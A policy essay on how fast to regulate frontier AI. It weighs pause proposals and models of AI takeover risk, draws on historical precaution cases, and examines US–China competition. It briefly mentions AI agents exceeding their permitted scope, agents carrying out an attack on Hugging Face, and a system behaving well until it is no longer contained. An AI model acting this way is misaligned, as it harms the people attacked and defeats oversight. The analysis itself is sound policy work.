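- **Fixed shares.** Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research. They have to publish the safety research, because a regulator can't easily tell it from work that makes models more capable, and a company gains little from capability work that it has to share with its rivals.
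- **Older models.** Companies may use AI to help develop new AI only if it finished training at least nine months ago.
- **A cap on risk.** Independent assessors with the same access as employees estimate how much danger each company creates, and no company may exceed, say, a 1% existential risk per month.

The group thinks the last option would be the hardest to do well, but the best if governments managed it. The limit adapts, so a company that finds a safer way to build AI can go faster. But assessors would have to produce a probability that nobody knows how to measure. The group admits that 1% a month is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

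The group supposes, "for the sake of example", that AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at almost all mental work. It estimates a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period if development continues at full speed. A cap on risk could lower this to about 40%. The delay could last about a year, which is how long the group thinks China would need to catch up if American companies stopped.

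The group spent about a week on the proposals and doesn't present them as finished. Its members are confident that governments should slow development aggressively once AI can automate coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to do so now, though all would start with a moderate trial.

### What the extra year would have to achieve

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, used these figures to ask whether a regulator could meet both a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month and a deadline for advances in AI. (Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is a different person from Gans.) The deadline requires that no advance arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control, which need not kill everyone.

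In Gan's model, a company divides its growing computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the danger from every later model. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive that research is:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling. Researchers have to halve the danger about 5.8 times, since 2<sup>5.8</sup> is roughly 57.
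2. If all the company's computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need about 17 months.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12.
4. If safety research were only 57% as productive as assumed, the work would take all 30 months (17.2 ÷ 0.57). Below that, no rule can keep both promises.

This is a minimum, because a company that devoted everything to safety would never develop the final model. Gan therefore tests a plan in which the company does only safety research for a year, then develops AI at the original pace. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original development with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

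The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. They receive nothing in the first two years, because the company doesn't serve them until month 30. These losses don't account for the chance that a catastrophe at full speed would have ended the services anyway.

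Better knowledge would let the promises be kept with less loss to customers. If the regulator were sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumed, the company could study safety for only 7.5 months before resuming development. Customers would lose about 4% of five years' services, again with an 8% chance of catastrophe.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger. Gan separates the danger of running a powerful model, which builds up every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. A slower company takes the same steps but runs dangerous models for longer. If safety research is useless, Gan's version of the fixed-shares rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. His version of the older-models rule, which uses a lag of 21 months instead of nine, would raise it by 16.8 points.

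The 8% figure follows from the AI Futures Project's guesses and Gan's own assumptions, and is not a forecast. Gan had no measurement of how productive safety research is, so he inferred it from the group's guess that a cap would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, treating the cap as a 12-month pause at the start. If the group had guessed 60% instead of 40%, the same method would have given less than half the productivity. The plan also relies on early safety research still working on much more capable models. If half of that knowledge became useless, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumed.

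The monthly ceiling protects people less than it may seem to. In this scenario, the ceiling is about 4.9% a month for three companies together. If the danger stayed at that level for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. Under the plan, the chance is much lower because the danger stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

Companies may be able to learn more without slowing down. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while development continues on schedule. With a budget of 11.5% of the services customers would get during the 18 months, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These figures come from the same kind of scenario, so they are no more reliable, but they show that a legislature could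 require safety research without requiring a delay.

### The people who die while others wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points to a different harm from delay. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and superintelligence might be able to prevent most of these deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease.

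His simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it succeeded, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

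Few people think the choice is between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety work steadily reduces the danger. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the risk of launching today and *r* the rate at which safety work lowers it. The annual death rate is *m*<sub>0</sub> before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> after it (1/1,400). The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

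or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Some examples:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 1.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |

Waits are longest when safety work moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves too little if the work is very slow and doesn't need to last long if it is very fast.

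The formula probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, which would mean 200 million deaths a year, while 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million. With the lower figure, if the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting more than four years.

Those 62 million deaths are about 0.8% of the world's population. So if superintelligence would have prevented all of them, delaying it by a year saves more lives than it loses when the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, the extra year lowers the chance of catastrophe by far more than that. Much of the difference between Bostrom and Gan comes from the numbers they use.

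The rest of the difference comes from whom they count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, and in his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that the paper leaves out other important factors. For someone who also cares about future generations, the main drawback of delay is that something else might wipe people out first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others, and to increase it if the risk from AI is small.

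Suppose the other dangers add up to a 0.1% chance of extinction a year, and superintelligence would remove them. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as another year lowers the AI risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. If that risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the wait is about 22 years. Bostrom's formula gives no wait at all for the same AI risk. Damon Binder compared the same two kinds of danger in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), but was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

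Bostrom and Gan also differ on when to pause. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system itself, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full release. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a year-long pause is at the start, while the models are still fairly safe. He finds that waiting about nine months is clearly better only if both safety research becomes more productive as AI improves and early findings lose much of their value.

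Bostrom doesn't claim that his calculations support a particular policy, partly because real pauses could go wrong. He worries, for example, that a pause could become irreversible, like the rule in the two-period example. Whenever a date for launching superintelligence arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they are neither old nor ill. A short pause could then become a permanent ban that nobody chose.

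### The numbers nobody has measured

Each of these models depends on a quantity for which researchers have, at best, partial evidence:

| Model | What decides the answer | Whether anyone has measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | How quickly people learn about the danger without using AI more widely | No |
| Joshua Gans | How much people learn from use before serious harm occurs | Partly for everyday harms, through incident reports; not for extinction |
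| Koh and Sanguanmoo | How likely the technology is to be harmful, and what scaling up or waiting would reveal | No; there are only expert estimates, which differ enormously |
| Li Gan | How much a month of safety research lowers the danger | No |
| Bostrom | The initial danger, how fast safety work lowers it and how much longer people would live | No |

Whether to count future generations isn't on the list because it is a value judgement, and no measurement will settle it.

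The productivity of safety research seems the most useful of these to study, because both Gan's and Bostrom's answers depend on it and researchers could measure something related. For example, a company could count how often its agents exceed their permitted scope per million runs, before and after applying a new safety technique, then check whether the technique still works on its next, more capable model. This would measure misbehaviour rather than the chance of extinction, and one might fall without the other. But if techniques regularly stopped working on the next model, a legislator would have good reason to doubt that an extra year would improve safety much.

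How much regulators learn from a delay also depends on what companies do during it. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows more than four times as fast during a pause if companies shift the freed computing power to safety research than if they use all of it to serve customers. If so, regulators would learn much less from the AI Futures Project's simplest option, a pause in which companies only serve customers, than from an equally long pause in which companies must do safety research and publish the results.

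## What earlier technologies show about acting too early and too late

Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the danger from AI, so people often argue from older technologies. Supporters of early rules cite asbestos and tobacco, where governments ignored warnings for decades. People who would wait say that exaggerated fears held back useful technologies such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

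Legislators need to know whether governments more often act too early or too late, and which error does more harm. The history of earlier technologies could show both. According to a report by the US National Academies, the economist Talbot Page pointed out in 1978 that choosing between the errors takes four numbers, the harm and the probability of each. Suppose a missed warning does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Restricting a technology is then worthwhile once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 10%, so a sensible government could find that nearly nine in ten of its restrictions were false alarms. A low number of false alarms might even mean that officials restrict too little.

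### The *Late Lessons* studies

*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), published by the European Environment Agency, is the best-known collection of missed warnings. In its 14 case studies, on subjects such as asbestos, overfishing and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, specialists dated the first credible warning and described how the authorities responded. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898. A century later the agency still expected many thousands of Europeans to die of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos dust.

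The editors asked the specialists to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times" rather than by hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The editors also looked for false alarms and invited industry to suggest some, but found none they thought strong enough to include.

The second volume followed in 2013. According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013), the editors chose its cases with advice from a board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy for occupational and environmental health. They approached only authors who had already studied a case extensively. This is a good way to get expert accounts, but people who spend years on a hazard probably tend to think that officials should have acted sooner. Most of the cases in both volumes are missed warnings because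 the editors were looking for them, so the cases can't show how common missed warnings are.

One chapter of the second volume does deal with false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected danger and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger didn't exist. Adding up the cases in their list gives this result:

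| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators didn't act | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| The complaint considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
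| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin, swine flu, food irradiation, a maize disease |

The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm is not always foolish. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected 12 soldiers at an American army base and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped after about 40 million vaccinations because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease, which by then had killed six people.

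One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, which would have been a kind of trigger rule. Some officials rejected the idea because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. The main worry about trigger rules for AI is also that the response would take too long after the trigger.

### Why four in 88 is not a base rate

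Hansen and Tickner upheld four of 88 complaints about overreaction, but that isn't a base rate, which would be the share of all precautionary measures that turned out to be unnecessary. To find the base rate, researchers would have to list the measures first and then check a random sample. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener similarly says that comparing American and European regulation requires "a representative sample of the trees". When the agency published the second volume, an announcement on PreventionWeb claimed that a precautionary approach is "nearly always beneficial", but the 88 cases it cited don't support that claim.

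The result also depends on the 32 uncertain cases. The four upheld complaints are about 5% of the total. If all 32 uncertain cases involved regulation and turned out to be harmless, the share would rise to 41%.

Critics also question how the cases were classified. The count first appeared in a journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) objected in a reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, that they called some risks "real" on weak grounds, such as a disputed statistical association or a deliberately cautious official assumption. He thinks this could explain why they found so few false alarms. They did list monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that US regulators treat as generally safe, as a real risk. The Scientific Alliance, writing on Cambridge Network, objected to a different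 label, calling it indefensible to say that the jury is still out on genetically modified crops. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms would remain few.

The most serious problem is that when a company drops an idea because it expects regulators to refuse it, the people who would have benefited never find out, so they can't complain. Of the four false alarms, only food irradiation mainly involved officials keeping a technology from the market. The other three were a warning label, a vaccination campaign and a decision to plant extra maize. This could mean that regulators rarely block harmless technologies, or that the method rarely detects it when they do.

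The agency argues nearly the reverse, that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on a known company, while the harm from doing nothing is spread out and arrives later. Both arguments seem right to the extent that they concern different losses. Officials can easily see what a company pays to comply, but they can't easily see future victims or lost inventions.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

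Tobacco is probably the clearest missed warning. In 1950 separate studies in Britain and the United States found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. In January 1954 American tobacco companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in hundreds of newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research. One company wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 internal document describing the strategy.

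After the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, the remaining doubt was mostly manufactured. Congress responded by requiring a weak warning label on cigarette packets from 1966 and barring states from requiring stronger ones. It didn't give the Food and Drug Administration general authority over tobacco until 2009. In 2014 the Surgeon General estimated that smoking and second-hand smoke had killed more than 20 million Americans since the 1964 report. Those deaths were irreversible, although governments could still tighten the rules and smokers could still quit.

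Oil companies used similar tactics. Scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson warned in 1965 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared forecasts by Exxon's own scientists, made between 1977 and 2003, with the warming that followed, and judged 63–83% of them accurate. In public the company emphasised the uncertainty, though it denies misleading anyone. People have released more than half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1990, and much of the resulting warming will last for centuries.

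In 1965, governments could have taxed emissions lightly or spent more on alternatives, and then done more as the evidence improved. They didn't need to ban coal and oil, since billions of people depended on them and had few substitutes.

Tobacco companies never said how much evidence would be enough, so they could always ask for more. An honest sceptic can avoid this by naming in advance a test result that would convince them, as Narayanan and others have recommended for AI. Many AI sceptics are independent academics, and the evidence on extinction is much weaker than the evidence on smoking was in 1964, so it would be unfair to assume that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is imitating the tobacco industry. Some AI company heads have also warned the public about their own products, which tobacco executives did not do.

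### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift upward and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still flying over Antarctica to find out what was causing the ozone hole. They agreed to halve the use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to have experts review the evidence at least every four years. They also let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on listed chemicals without every country having to ratify the change. As the evidence improved, they agreed to a complete phase-out, with a 1996 deadline for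 the main CFCs in rich countries.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long term and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The size of the benefit depends on how analysts value lives saved far in the future, but even a hundredth of it would exceed the cost. The ozone layer is recovering, though scientists don't expect the Antarctic hole to close fully until about the 2060s. Some of the replacement gases warm the climate, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

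The treaty on CFCs has been classed as both early and late action. Its admirers say that governments acted before they had proof. The European Environment Agency includes CFCs among its missed warnings, because 13 years passed between the first warning and the treaty. CFCs are also on Hansen and Tickner's list of alleged overreactions, because a sceptical book had made that claim. Anyone who tries to count early and late decisions has to settle such disagreements first.

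CFCs were easier to restrict than AI is likely to be. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and they could sell the replacements. A CFC factory is also hard to copy, unlike a file of model weights.

### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA guidelines

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that someone might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics, though nobody had been harmed and nobody could estimate the odds.

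About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and not to do the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to keep their federal funding, but that private companies could ignore.

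Researchers then tested some of the fears directly. In one set of experiments, they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The institutes began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978 and continued in the following years.

The rules did slow some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England to work with the human insulin gene, and the experiment failed because of contamination. A rival team had already succeeded with artificially made DNA, which the guidelines treated more leniently. The new insulin became available to patients in 1982. The delay to some other research is harder to measure, and James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

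The guidelines were easy to relax partly because they weren't a statute. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none. If it had passed one, a later Congress would have had to find time to repeal it. But guidelines that depend on grants would do little to restrain AI companies, which don't need the government's money. An equivalent of the mouse experiment would also be much harder to design for superintelligence, because the system might behave well until it was no longer contained.

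### Nuclear power

People who think precaution can kill often cite nuclear power. Burning coal causes deadly air pollution even when nothing goes wrong, so closing or cancelling a reactor can lead to more deaths if coal replaces it. The National Academies note that erring on the side of caution protects people only under certain conditions. One is that removing a suspected hazard doesn't create significant new risks, but closing or cancelling reactors often did.

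Officials knew that a serious reactor accident was possible but not how likely it was. According to Hansen and Tickner, a 1975 American study estimated that each reactor had between a 1 in 250 and a 1 in 25,000 chance a year of an accident like the one that later happened at Three Mile Island. With 100 reactors, that means anywhere from one accident every two and a half years to one every 250 years.

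The estimates of what caution cost vary just as widely:

- **Worldwide.** Peter Lang calculated in 2017 that up to 9.5 million deaths could have been avoided if nuclear power had kept expanding and getting cheaper as it did at first. This extends a short early trend for decades, so it is better as an extreme scenario than as an estimate.
- **Germany.** Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied the reactors that Germany closed after the Fukushima accident of 2011. In a 2019 draft they put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from some 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. The version they published in 2022 gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion.
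- **Japan.** Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that shutting down reactors after Fukushima raised electricity prices, so people heated their homes less. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014, more than the accident itself had caused by their count.

The German and Japanese studies are more convincing because they compare what happened with a fairly modest alternative in which existing reactors kept running. But they are evidence about closing working plants after an accident, not about regulating a new technology early.

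It is much less clear that fear of accidents stopped Americans from building new reactors. Hansen and Tickner point out that by late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Supporters of nuclear power reply that changing safety rules were one reason reactors cost so much. Both explanations are probably true, and nobody has separated the two effects well enough to say how many deaths safety regulation caused.

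A government can repeal a ban on reactors in a day, but it can't quickly replace the engineers and suppliers who have left the industry. AI companies might recover faster from a pause, because they would still have their computers and models.

### Genetically modified crops

European governments largely stopped approving new genetically modified crops from the late 1990s until 2004. They had no good evidence that the approved crops harmed people, but campaigners feared long-term effects on health and wildlife. Large reviews have since found no sign that the crops on the market are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones.

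The best-known estimate of the harm from delay concerns Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, a cause of blindness and death in children. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that a decade's delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India alone, assuming that the rice was ready in the early 2000s. But Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that plant breeders had still not produced a variety that yielded as well as ordinary rice, so farmers might not have grown it even with permission. The Philippines approved the rice in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

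The evidence on ordinary crops is also mixed. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that genetically modified varieties raised yields by 22% on average. The US National Academies found in 2016 that national yields of the main crops had not grown noticeably faster since American farmers adopted genetically modified varieties. Europe therefore gave up some benefit, but the amount is very uncertain.

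### What the cases can support

Side by side, the six cases look like this:

| Case | What people knew | What governments did | What the error or rule cost | What they could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Strong evidence from the 1950s | Weak labels, then slow tightening | Millions of deaths | The policy, not the deaths |
| Fossil fuels | A credible warning by 1965 | Little for decades | Damage that is still growing | Very little of the warming |
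| CFCs | A good theory and a visible ozone hole | Limits with regular reviews | Little compared with the benefits | The limits; most of the ozone loss, slowly |
| Recombinant DNA | A plausible fear without cases | Containment rules, then relaxation | Some delayed research | Nearly everything |
| Nuclear power | Real danger, disputed odds | Stricter rules, and closures in some countries | Possibly many deaths from coal smoke | The law quickly, the industry slowly |
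| Genetically modified crops | No good evidence of harm to health | Long delays in Europe and elsewhere | Disputed; possibly large for Golden Rice | The rules, not the lost years |

Acting too early and acting too late have both killed people. In these cases alone, missed warnings seem to have done more harm, mainly because of tobacco. But people who compile such lists choose memorable cases, and the greatest harm from excessive caution may be the loss of inventions that nobody knows about. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to the first volume accepts that too much precaution can also be expensive.

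AI also differs from all six cases, and some of the differences favour acting early while others favour waiting. It is developing faster. Thirteen years passed between the warning about CFCs and the treaty, whereas ChatGPT had existed for only four by December 2026. This speed favours acting earlier, but it also means that a detailed rule will go out of date sooner. The few companies that can build frontier models are easier to regulate than millions of smokers or drivers, although their number could grow as training gets cheaper. The possible benefits of AI are much larger than those of spray cans or even insulin, so society could lose more from a false alarm than it did from any in the table. It would lose much less if narrower AI systems could provide most of those benefits, as supporters of a ban expect.

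The greatest difference from AI extinction is that humanity survived every mistake in the table; otherwise no one could have recorded them. A legislator who uses these cases to estimate the probability of extinction from AI is assuming that mistakes with AI would be as survivable as these were, which the cases can't test.

The cases are more useful for deciding how to write a rule. The two early actions that worked best were easy to change as people learned more. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol and American officials relaxed the DNA guidelines without needing a new treaty or law each time. Congress could similarly require reviews of an AI rule on fixed dates and let an agency tighten or loosen its limits. The FRONTIER Act is less flexible, because it would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it.

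Hansen and Tickner found that false alarms did less damage when people had an alternative, as shoppers did when food producers relied on good hygiene instead of irradiation. A legislature that restricts the most dangerous AI systems could therefore reduce the harm from a false alarm by leaving safer medical and scientific tools unrestricted.

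## Does one country's law help if its rivals do not follow?

Regular reviews help a legislature correct its own mistakes, but they don't bind anyone abroad. The objection that legislators hear most often to strict AI rules is that a country that slows down will lose its lead to China without becoming any safer. It rests on four premises:

1. The rules would slow American companies appreciably.
2. China is close enough to overtake them.
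3. China would not restrain itself.
4. A Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one.

### How much a rule slows the leader

The first premise hardly applies to process rules. If a law adds two weeks of paperwork before each release, a company can develop its next model in the meantime, so every model arrives two weeks late, but the delays don't add up. Disclosure could also help rivals if it revealed technical secrets, which is why the American state laws let developers redact what they publish.

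Unlike incident reports, a six-month pause in development delays a country's progress by about six months. The China argument is therefore a serious objection to a pause or a ban, but not to incident reports.

### How close China is

In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by about three months on average. Many of the strongest open models were Chinese by then, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile, and neither is reliable to the month. Both also predate most of the models released in 2026.

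The lag is not the same as the time China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers can study American models and train on their output, which would help them reach the point where the Americans stopped but not go beyond it. They also have fewer advanced chips. The AI Futures Project guesses that catching up would take about a year, which seems plausible.

American officials describe a larger lead. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If the lead in models were that large, the United States could slow down for a while and stay ahead, so these claims weaken the second premise.

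### The fight over chips

A country can try to lengthen its lead by withholding chips from its rivals. About 29,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed for 100 days, could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the American state laws.

The H200 is Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it, in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. If all these chips were as fast as an H200, they could carry out about 30 such training runs at once.

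None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. The Chinese government had restricted the purchases, according to a company filing described in HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centers. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States would be exempt. Beijing threatened countermeasures (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged under oath that buyers had diverted some American AI chips to China, according to a congressman quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's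 Huang about national security* (2026).

Members of both parties want to put tighter chip controls on China into the annual defence bill. According to Lau and colleagues, one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. NVIDIA's Huang argues that a complete ban would give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales* (2026)).

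Beijing has restricted Nvidia's H200 chip, and China seems determined to build its own chips whether or not America sells to it. That makes it less likely that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hopes. The diverted chips show that bans can be evaded, though they may still slow a rival.

The Trump administration opposes safety rules partly because they might cause the United States to lose its lead over China, yet it approved chip sales that could have shortened that lead. Trump has also suggested letting China buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years.

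### What China already restricts

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. This is closer to a licence than anything in American law. But the assessment deals largely with political content, and the rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. A 2025 government framework discusses loss of control, but it isn't binding.

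These rules are poor evidence that China would limit dangerous research. They do show that Beijing is willing to make its AI companies wait for approval, and the H200 restrictions show that it will deny them useful hardware for strategic reasons. China would probably restrain its developers if its leaders thought AI threatened their own control. It is harder to tell whether they think so. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi Jinping told Trump in November that their countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Such a statement commits him to very little.

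### Whether a Chinese lead would be more dangerous

If a system kills everyone, it makes no difference which country built it. The fourth premise therefore holds for extinction risk only if Chinese developers are less careful, or more willing to use AI as a weapon.

There is some evidence that Chinese AI companies are less careful. When the Future of Life Institute graded AI companies on safety in 2025, the Chinese companies received Ds and Fs. But no company did better than a C+, and the grades depended partly on how much each company published. OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, so Bessent was wrong when he told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models.

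People may also want the United States to stay ahead because they fear what an authoritarian government would do with superintelligence. This concern about who holds power is reasonable, but a legislator should weigh it separately from the risk of human extinction.

### The race as a game

Several works, including *Against racing to AGI* (2025), present the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that both dislike. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can.) In that paper's version, each country gets 3 if both hold back, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. If both race, each gets something in between, say 1.

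The last column of this table adds a shared danger. It takes 2 from each country whenever at least one of them races:

| United States | China | Payoffs without the danger (US, China) | Payoffs with the danger (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

If there is no danger, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. If there is, it should still race if China races (−1 is better than −2), but should hold back if China holds back (3 is better than 2). Mutual restraint is then stable as long as each country trusts the other. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND similarly found in 2025 that cooperation can be stable when the harm from the danger exceeds the advantage of moving first.

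Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion because he studies a race already under way, in which each country expects its rival to keep accelerating. Only the two rows of the table where China races then apply. The danger lowers the United States' score by 2 in both rows, so it does not affect the American choice.

His model compares deploying AGI first with letting the rival do so. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the probability that it is safe and *D* the damage that a catastrophe does to each country. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

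Deploy first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Let the rival deploy: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels, and deploying first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. For example, if *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *π* is 50% and *D* is 200, deploying first is worth 50 − 100 − 10, or −60, and letting the rival deploy is worth −100. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, these become −960 and −1,000. Both countries expect to lose, but each still does better by 40 if it goes first.

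Tan calls the range in which countries deploy AGI despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. With a *D* of 200, a country would deploy AGI worth more than 20, but would expect a loss unless AGI was worth more than 220. With a *D* of 2,000, it would still deploy above 20, but would expect a loss unless AGI was worth more than 2,020.

### What would change the result

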